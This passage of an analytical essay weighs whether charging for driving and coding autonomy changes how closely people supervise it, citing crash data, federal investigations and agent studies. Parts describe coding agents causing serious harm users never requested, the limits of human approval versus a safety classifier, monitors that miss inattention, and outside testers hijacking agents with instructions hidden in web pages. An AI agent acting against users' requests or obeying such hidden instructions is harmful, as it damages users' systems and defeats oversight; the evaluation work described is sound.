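Car insurance can do something similar for drivers. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade said it would cut its rate by about half for each mile a Tesla drove with Full Self-Driving, starting in Arizona. A driver who normally pays 10 cents a mile for insurance and covers 1,000 automated miles a month would save about $50 a month, half the cost of the subscription. If the discount reflects real claims, drivers can learn something about risk from it that they can't learn from Tesla's marketing, and Tesla has a reason to make the system safer, since cheaper insurance makes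 the subscription easier to sell.

But the discount rewards drivers for switching the system on, whether or not they watch the road. Claims depend on the driver as well as the software, so if drivers become less attentive, the insurer will find out only after claims rise.

### How to measure the effect of liability

The appeal in *Benavides* could test how much liability affects carmakers' safety decisions. If the court upholds the punitive damages, carmakers will face a much larger possible bill for supervised driving in Florida, while the technology and the price stay the same. If liability matters a great deal, Tesla and its rivals should respond with stricter driver monitoring or tighter limits on where their systems work. If they change nothing, the early-release view will look stronger. But carmakers usually release the same software nationwide and have other reasons to improve it,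 so researchers would need internal documents or very good timing to isolate the cause of any change.

Europe allows a cleaner comparison because the new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. Researchers could compare how quickly vendors repair faults in otherwise similar products released before and after that date. If the liability view is right, vendors should repair the newer products faster, at least where they can update them separately from the older ones.

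The most direct evidence would be a price for the risk. A carmaker could offer the same car and software under two contracts, one that leaves crash costs with the owner and one in which the carmaker accepts them, and publish both prices. General Motors will have to settle something like this before 2028, and Tesla already has to for the Cybercab. If the difference is only a few dollars a month, fear of liability can't explain why carmakers avoid eyes-off driving, but if it is hundreds, the fear is probably well founded. Settlement totals would also help, even without names, because there are too few published verdicts to show what share of the harm vendors pay for.

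## Do people who pay for autonomy supervise it less?

Suppose a driver watches the road 95% of the time when driving by hand, 80% with a free driving assistant, and 75% with the same assistant at $99 a month. In this example, using the assistant lowers attention by 15 percentage points, and paying for it lowers attention by another 5. A simple comparison of subscribers with other drivers would combine these two effects. It would also reflect differences in who subscribes, since people who dislike watching the road may be more likely to do so.

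Charging for autonomy does some harm of its own if paying lowers users' attention further than autonomy already does. If it doesn't, a system that BYD gives away is as much of a problem as one that Tesla charges for. Nearly all the evidence is about the effect of autonomy rather than payment, and most of it comes from cars.

### How drivers behave when the car steers

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies that IIHS ran with MIT's AgeLab. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than when driving unassisted.

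Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group had improved attention reminders, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. That isn't a fair test of the reminders, because the researchers had started recruiting only people who did a lot of motorway driving.

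In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of these warnings, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated, but they also looked away from the road more often in the seconds around each reminder. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its customers were becoming more careful.

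These were small studies of older cars, and one Tesla driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts. But they help separate the effects of autonomy from those of payment. The Volvo drivers had borrowed their cars, so they can't have been trying to get their money's worth from a subscription.

An older survey is consistent with this. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) found that 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot came with every new Tesla at the time. Many of its users therefore over-trusted a system that had no separate price.

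The large gap between Tesla and Nissan could reflect the customers or the design. Some evidence suggests that design matters. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. In a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that people whose cars allowed this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Survey answers are weaker evidence than video of actual driving, though.

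### What Ford's subscription removes

Ford's BlueCruise is the clearest case of paying for less monitoring. A Mustang Mach-E can steer and control its speed without a subscription, but it checks both the driver's gaze and grip on the wheel. A subscription removes the grip check on approved highways, though the car still checks gaze.

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses the car's own camera to reconstruct the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, Texas. The driver, who was following directions to a charging station, looked at the central screen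 for four of those seconds and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

He therefore watched the road for one second out of five, yet the car classified him as attentive. Ford's system warned drivers only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance reset the timer. He may well have been sincere when he later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

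The second driver, in Philadelphia, was drunk, probably using her phone, and driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Ford's camera couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Her case is weaker evidence about ordinary subscribers, because alcohol and speed would have made her dangerous in any car.

The San Antonio driver had not paid separately for BlueCruise, because his car came with three years of it free. His crash shows that a driver can rely too much on a hands-free system without paying a monthly fee for it, though one crash can't show how common this is.

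### Crash rates

Drivers can pay less attention without crashing more if the software prevents more accidents than their lapses cause. The best independent figures come from IIHS and its data arm, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which collects claims from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States.

HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or the full ProPILOT Assist system brought no further improvement. BMW's partial automation likewise brought no statistically significant gain beyond its other safety features.

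Better headlights may explain why a later study of police reports from 17 states appeared to contradict this. IIHS reported in 2024 that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while Rogues with everything except the automated steering had 54% fewer. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. The difference was greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights.

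Neither study could tell whether the system was on during a crash, so the average could mask a real benefit or a real harm. By contrast, IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the fullest package of crash avoidance features on Mazdas was associated with a 39% fall in claims for damage to other people's property. Most of these simpler features act only in an emergency, so they don't give the driver a reason to stop watching.

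Tesla's more recent *Article 39*, from its application for European approval, reports rates of major collisions that are 40% to 69% lower with its Full Self-Driving system than when people drive Teslas by hand with the safety features on. If the system caused that difference, it prevents more major collisions than any loss of attention causes.

Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust these figures for traffic, weather or time of day. Drivers choose when to switch the system on and may drive by hand in hard conditions. Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a letter to federal regulators and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims "weak and misleading".

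Tesla also argues that its drivers stay attentive, because only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver monitoring warning. That is still about 13 million lane changes. A lack of warnings is reassuring only if the monitor catches distraction, which Ford's did not do in San Antonio. Tesla's monitor is different and may be much better, but a count of its warnings can't establish that.

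In the same application, Tesla asks for permission to let the car begin manoeuvres even when it has just warned the driver for inattention. Tesla argues that its lane changes are safer than a person's. If so, waiting for the driver may add little safety. But the request is odd, because Tesla also argues that supervision helps keep its system safe.

### Federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety and can order recalls, has been investigating several aspects of Tesla's supervised system, including whether drivers watch the road and whether watching is enough to make the system safe.

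In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that they had run red lights or driven into opposing lanes. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Several cars stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red. A driver who has watched the car stop has little reason to expect this. The agency wants to know whether such sudden actions "forestall the driver's supervision".

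The other large investigation, which followed Johna Story's death in Arizona, concerns poor visibility, such as glare or dust. In the nine crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers, the system either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

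These cases suggest that buyers' inattention is not the only problem. A driver has to notice the hazard, realise that the car hasn't detected it, and act in the time that is left. Even a very attentive driver might fail if the car gives no sign of what it is about to do.

Recent deaths add to the concern but are hard to interpret. In June 2026, NHTSA began looking into a Texas crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver said he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further federal filings, which the public can read only in redacted form.

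Crash counts don't give a fair comparison between brands either. Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes with supervised systems between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all that NHTSA received, while Ford filed 35. But Tesla's cars usually report crashes to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes.

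### Marketing to elderly drivers

In 2026 Tesla promoted its supervised driving system as a way for old people to keep their independence. In March it shared a video of an 87-year-old woman trying a Cybertruck and wrote that the system "can give you back your freedom". In July it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman named Lois, who uses her Tesla for errands and family visits. Tesla's instructions require drivers using the system to watch the road and be ready to take over.

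Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes a lawyer who argues that slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems make someone "a poor backup for the software". The point is sound, though injury lawyers have an interest in making it. Osmonbekov also cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals than drivers aged 45 to 64. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's software handles red lights, among other situations, so the driver and the software may both handle traffic signals poorly.

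In September, a car channel published an interview with Larry, a 98-year-old in New Mexico who had bought a new Model Y. He said that he didn't want to look at every intersection and no longer did, and that he trusted Tesla's FSD system "100%". *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk shared the clip with a heart emoji and that it passed nine million views.

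Larry understood the risk quite well, since he also said he was taking a chance and had good odds. He had bought capability and was using it to free up his time. Tesla's terms don't offer customers that free time, but its chief executive was promoting one who took it.

Whether the system makes old people more dangerous depends partly on whether they would drive without it. A 93-year-old who would drive anyway may be much safer with the software, even if she supervises it badly. Someone who had given up driving and starts again because of an advertisement adds a new risk to the road, but also gains a good deal of freedom. Tesla would need to know how many customers fall into each group before it could say, as Musk did, that the system "enables safer mobility" for old people.

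One defence of supervised driving is that any inattention is the driver's own choice. A company weakens this defence when it advertises the pleasure of not having to drive, because the advertising encourages that choice.

### Approving commands by habit

Drivers lose attention partly because they have too little to do. Developers who approve a coding agent's commands one by one have the opposite problem of too many requests. Anthropic published a study in August 2026 that measured how well they cope.

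Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command actually ran.

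The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands. Auto mode's classifier reviewed the same commands and blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures can be used to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people too.

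Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through requests quickly would also reach the fiftieth sooner. Unless Anthropic chose the moment for each dangerous command at random, some of the drop could have occurred because these people made up more of the testers later on.

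Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but that is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, which is better evidence of how closely they pay attention. They often want to change a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading it.

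By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users paid nothing extra to write these rules, and many of the rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice allowed almost anything.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

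Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default and longer runs can bring in more revenue. It also designed the comparison and chose which commands counted as dangerous. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's live database is at stake would probably read more carefully. However, people who know a researcher is watching might be more careful than usual.

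These problems would have to be very large to reverse the finding. If real developers were three times as alert as the testers, they would still catch only about 41% of the commands. A more serious problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands by mistake, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses it, included any block.

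Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model judged how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same overall rate of serious harm. The systems might flag them that often if a blocked command is itself a reason to flag a session.

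Experience changes how people supervise as well as how much. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

So at least some people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead, which may be a better use of their time. But the experienced users in these figures aren't a random sample. People who stay long enough to become experienced may have trusted the agent more from the start, or may give it harder work that needs more correction.

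### Replacing the human reviewer

If people catch so little, it may be sensible to stop relying on them, as Anthropic argues for auto mode. The earlier model of a vendor's incentives assumed that buyers caught half of the system's harmful mistakes, so harm doubled when they stopped watching. If they catch only 13.6%, harm rises by about 16% when they stop watching. Replacing them with a check that catches 89% would cut harm by 87%, at least for mistakes like the ones in the study.

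The argument is hard to apply to supervised driving. Ford's and Tesla's systems monitor the driver, but the driver still has to notice what the car misses. If a carmaker could build a reliable replacement for the driver's attention, it would have close to an eyes-off car.

Even for software, the study tested the kind of mistake a machine is good at catching, a command that looks dangerous in any project. Developers have an advantage when a command looks ordinary but is wrong for their particular project, for instance because it deletes a folder named "old" that holds the only copy of last year's accounts. The testers were working on unfamiliar code, so they had no such knowledge.

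When one company supplies both the agent and its check, the two may also share blind spots, especially if similar training produced them. The vendor also decides how strict the check is, and a stricter check interrupts more work, which annoys customers and can reduce revenue under usage-based pricing. Developers who review commands themselves may do it badly, but they have no reason to want a dangerous command to go through.

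Anthropic has dealt with some of this by paying outsiders to attack the check. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another secret. The classifier's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None succeeded in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that feature.

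Anthropic chose and paid these testers, so a customer still has to trust its account of the results. A large customer could run a similar test itself by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous commands into its developers' sessions and counting how many the check stops. It could also have another company's model review the agent's work. People could then focus on plans, which they seem to read, and on the high-stakes changes that Anthropic still advises them to review themselves.

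### Whether paying lowers attention further

Paying for autonomy could plausibly lead people to supervise it less. Someone who pays $99 a month may switch the system on more often to get their money's worth, or may assume that an expensive product must be good. Paying could also lead people to supervise it more, because they may take more trouble to learn what the system can't do.

Francesca Gino's *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (2008), the closest study to this question, reports three experiments in which people gave more weight to advice they paid for than to free advice of the same quality. She attributed this to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to keep using something because one has already paid for it. Relying on an agent's judgement is similar to taking advice, so the result would suggest that subscribers supervise less. But journals have retracted other papers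 by Gino over problems with the data, so this finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

Other experiments have tested whether paying more for a product makes people use it more. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer randomly gave discounts to some people buying theatre season tickets. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro studied a water disinfectant in Zambia. People who were willing to pay more were more likely to use it, but the amount they actually paid made no clear difference.

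If driving assistance follows the same pattern as the disinfectant, subscribers may well rely on it more than other drivers do, but only because the people who subscribe are already keen on it. Cutting the price would then bring in less keen customers without making existing ones more attentive. If it follows the same pattern as the theatre tickets, a higher price would lead subscribers to drive more miles with the system on, and possibly to trust it more.

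Researchers could use the free month that comes with each new Tesla to test whether paying makes drivers less attentive. Drivers gain experience with the system gradually, but the charge starts on a particular day. If drivers who keep the system suddenly began to look away more when they made the first payment, the payment would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to compare the same people before and after, because the owners who cancel are probably more sceptical of the system. Drivers who decide to subscribe in the first week may already feel like paying customers, which would make a sudden change at the first payment harder to detect.

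Tesla records warnings from its cabin camera, so it could probably run this comparison in an afternoon. Outsiders can't.

### A trial with random prices

The Zambian study also provides a good design for a proper experiment, because it varied the price twice. A carmaker could do the same with new customers:

1. Offer each customer the system at a price chosen at random, say $49 or $99 a month.
2. After customers accept, give a random half of each group a surprise refund, so that they get the system free for six months.
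3. Give every customer the same software, instructions and driver monitoring.
4. Record how many miles each person drives with the system on, and how much of that time they spend looking away from the road.

To isolate the effect of paying, researchers could compare customers who accepted a $99 price and paid it with customers who accepted it but were refunded, since both groups were equally willing to pay. Comparing refunded customers from the $99 and $49 groups would show whether a higher price attracts people who watch the system less. A further group that received the system without asking for it would help measure the effect of autonomy alone.

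The trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose drivers look away 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between drivers. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take about 400 drivers in each group, by the usual statistical standards. Tesla adds far more subscriptions than that every quarter. Showing a difference in crashes would take far more drivers, because crashes are rare.

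A surprise refund might please people enough to change how they drive, so the researchers should also give some paying customers an unrelated gift of the same value. They should measure gaze directly, too, because the IIHS drivers learned to respond to the warnings without watching the road.

The same experiment would be easier with coding agents. A vendor could randomise what customers pay for a hands-off mode, giving it to some for free. With customers' consent to occasional tests, it could plant one harmless imitation of a dangerous command in each customer's work and measure how many people notice it in the logs, and how quickly. If paying and non-paying customers noticed the command equally often, the vendor could set the price without worrying about its effect on attention, and concentrate on how the mode itself affects attention.

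## Does revenue from autonomy pay for safety?

Drivers pay Tesla about a billion dollars a year for supervised driving, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that it spends on safety. Vendors seldom publish safety budgets. A published budget would also be hard to interpret, because teaching a car to recognise cyclists both improves the product and makes it safer.

Outsiders can observe the hardware a vendor installs, the tests it discloses, the checks it provides for free and the releases it holds back. These are imperfect signs of how much the vendor spends on safety. For instance, Anthropic gave up some revenue when it stopped charging subscribers for its automated check, but that doesn't show what the check cost to build.

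### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as sandboxing, internal test results and testing by outsiders, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing.

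The gaps varied by type of agent.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Lower, since many wait for the user after each turn | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | High, with little chance to step in | 60% |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | Low while the customer designs them, medium to high once running | 66% |

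By this measure, developers disclose less about the more autonomous types, but a different count suggests they disclose more. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy. The developers of four of these disclosed safety tests of the agent itself, while none of the developers of the other 17 did. If autonomy made no difference, the chance of all four falling among the 13 would be about 2.6%.

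Who made the agent seems to matter more than how autonomous it is. The four agents come from OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent and Codex), Anthropic (Claude Code) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the sample. But Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it, although security researchers had reported several ways to hijack it.

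The index also covers only public information, so it can miss safety spending that companies don't disclose. An enterprise vendor may show its test results to customers privately. HubSpot, which sells business agents, reported that an outside firm had tested its defences against hackers but didn't publish the method or the results.

Even so, the gaps weaken the reliability view, which holds only if buyers can see how safe a product is. Staufer and colleagues also recorded each agent's price, so a researcher could check whether vendors that charge extra for autonomy disclose more. But the disclosing group has only four agents, so the result would be weak evidence for now.

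### Waymo's record

Outcome data are better for cars than for software agents, and Waymo and Tesla earn money from driving autonomy in very different ways. Waymo sells rides in driverless cars that it operates, so it bears most of the losses when its driving causes a crash. Tesla mainly sells supervised software to drivers who stay responsible. If bearing losses makes a company spend more on safety, Waymo should spend more per car than Tesla.

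The hardware fits that prediction. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles have 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, while Tesla's cars use eight cameras to see the road. Waymo spends more on sensors, but liability may not be the reason. Elon Musk has long argued that cameras are enough, and a supervised car can manage with less hardware because the driver is there as a backup. Level 3 cars needed expensive extra parts because the driver might not be available as a backup.

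The best independent evidence on Waymo's crashes comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four urban areas. Their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

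Until June 2025, Waymo had to report even tiny bumps to federal regulators, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to anyone. To compare the two fairly, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of every crash involving a highly automated vehicle and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes would have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with Smart Cities Dive's figure of 4.06 for people.

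That judgement is subjective, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. The study also excludes freeways, where Waymo didn't yet run driverless cars. And 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, which lowers the number of injuries. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result shows that Waymo crashes less than people do on average, which is easier than crashing less than careful drivers do.

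Waymo's newer figures cover more than 270 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Waymo produced these numbers itself, but IIHS found a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes on the earlier, smaller sample.

An older study used insurance claims, which are closer to what Waymo pays for. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

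### Tesla's record

According to Electrek, Tesla says that its customers have one major collision per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. The first figure is based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Taken at face value, these figures make supervised driving eight times safer.

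Researchers told Reuters that Tesla's comparison exaggerates the benefit, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). They objected that Tesla counts its own crashes only when they set off an airbag, while the American rate it uses for comparison includes much milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.

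Tesla's account of its method shows how the first problem arises. Tesla takes the American rate from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved. Suppose two cars collide at a junction, one has to be towed, and no airbag goes off in either. That crash adds two vehicles to the American count, but it would add nothing to Tesla's count even if one of the cars were a Tesla using the supervised system.

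Tesla admits that its American average has limitations and says the fairest comparison is with manually driven Teslas. That comparison avoids the problem of the cars' ages, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's claims have so many holes that "we can conclude nothing useful" from them.

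Federal crash reports are less flattering but have their own problems. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, reports 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. Its growth figures imply about 350 in the same months of 2025.

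Some of that increase comes from greater use, since subscriptions grew by 67% over the year. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. Even if that is right, the software may not have got worse, because more of the driving was on city streets, which are harder. The share of supervised miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026.

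### Why their miles can't be compared

| | Waymo, studied by IIHS | Waymo's own figures | Tesla's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prevents crashes | The software | The software | The software and an attentive driver |
| Miles | 50 million | Over 270 million | About 4.4 billion |
| Roads | City streets, no freeways | Waymo's service areas in five cities | All types, more than half of them highway |
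| What counts | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police | Crashes that injure someone, whoever was at fault | Collisions severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same urban areas | Human benchmarks for the same cities | The average American driver |
| Result | 68% fewer | 82% fewer | 88% fewer |

Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates are not directly comparable. Waymo says it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes, or one per 1.5 million miles. Tesla's rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles is less than a third of that, but Waymo's count includes crashes with minor injuries, and its cars drove on city streets with no human to correct the software. Tesla's drivers may have prevented many collisions that the software would have caused, and nobody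 has published a count of those.

Tesla's taxis should be easier to compare with Waymo's. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, by Tesla's own measure of human driving, people were four times safer than its taxis in Austin. But the sample was small, and companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report minor crashes. One of Tesla's reported crashes happened at 2 mph, though Tesla later revised its report to add that someone had gone to hospital. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab service, but that number can't be turned into a rate without the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

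### Does bearing the losses explain the difference?

Compared with Tesla, Waymo bears more of the losses, fits more sensors and publishes better data, as the liability view predicts. But the two companies also differ in their engineers, their histories and what they are trying to build, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

A better comparison is between Tesla's taxis and its customers' cars. As noted earlier, Tesla keeps its taxis to small areas and puts safety drivers in some of them. It also uses remote operators, who intervened five times in the incidents covered by the latest federal reports, according to Motorhead. When a customer is responsible, Tesla lets similar software drive on any type of road. Tesla therefore takes more precautions when it would pay for a crash, although some of the difference exists because a car with nobody at the wheel needs more protection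 whoever is liable.

Cruise, the taxi business that General Motors wound down, is a counterexample. It also operated its own cars and bore the losses. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and regulators later penalised Cruise for not fully reporting the crash. Cruise had strong financial reasons to avoid the crash and to handle it well afterwards. Bearing the losses may still have made Cruise more careful, but evidently not careful enough.

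Waymo is also a poor example of autonomy revenue paying for safety. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, far more than it earns from passengers in a year. Investors have probably paid for most of its safety work because they expect large revenue later, which depends on the cars not hurting people now. If other companies are like Waymo, the expectation of a premium for autonomy can lead investors to fund safety years before customers pay that premium, provided the company expects to be blamed for what goes wrong.

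Tesla has taken on some of its customers' losses by selling them car insurance. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* explains that customers who drive more with the system on get a larger discount on their premium. If one of these customers crashes, Tesla pays the covered claim even if the driver was to blame, so its share of the loss is much higher than it would be in court. But the discount also makes the subscription more attractive, so Tesla might offer it even if fewer claims didn't fully justify it.

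### Paying extra to keep agents under control

Some software vendors sell protection as a separate product. One example is Microsoft's Agent 365, a system for managing a company's AI agents. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) explains that the system gives each agent its own identity, so administrators can see which agents exist, control what each one can access and shut down those nobody needs. Microsoft put it on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month.

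Microsoft's E3 and E5 business plans don't include Agent 365, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026). Companies on those plans can buy it separately or move to the new top plan, E7. Foley (2026) reports in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* that E7 combines E5 with Agent 365, Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and identity and network protections.

Microsoft licenses users rather than agents, and sets no fixed limit on how many agents one licensed user can oversee. This is sensible because if the price were $15 per agent, a company could save money by leaving its less important agents unmanaged, and people probably already watch those least.

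Customers pay separately to run the agents. Redress Compliance's *Microsoft Agent 365 licensing guide* warns that one agent running every night can use more than $180,000 a year in metered credits, enough to buy Agent 365 for 1,000 people for the year. Redress sells advice on negotiating with Microsoft, so it has reason to choose an alarming example. But if heavy use is anywhere near that expensive, Microsoft stands to earn far more from running agents than from governing them. It might even earn more by giving Agent 365 away, if feeling in control led customers to run more agents.

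Coding tools offer different controls on different plans. Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans let an administrator limit the agent's autonomy. Individual subscribers have no administrator, so the person annoyed by permission prompts also decides whether to keep them. In late 2025, Anthropic and Cursor listed audit logs, which record who did what, as a feature of their Enterprise plans but not their Team plans. A small company could therefore limit its agents' autonomy more easily than it could get a full record of what they had done.

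Vendors of tools for building agents often leave protection to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 13 enterprise products described guardrails the customer could set up but no sandbox or other containment. Even when these guardrails cost nothing extra, the customer has to know they exist and switch them on.

### Boeing's optional indicator

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a safety feature that cost extra. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack (AOA). Boeing sold a cockpit display of this angle as an option, but it intended every plane to have the AOA Disagree alert, a warning that would appear when the two sensors gave different readings.

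By mistake, the software tied the free alert to the paid display, so the alert worked only on planes whose buyers had bought the display. About four-fifths of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it didn't endanger the plane, and scheduled the fix for a 2020 software update. It didn't tell airlines or the regulator until after the first crash.

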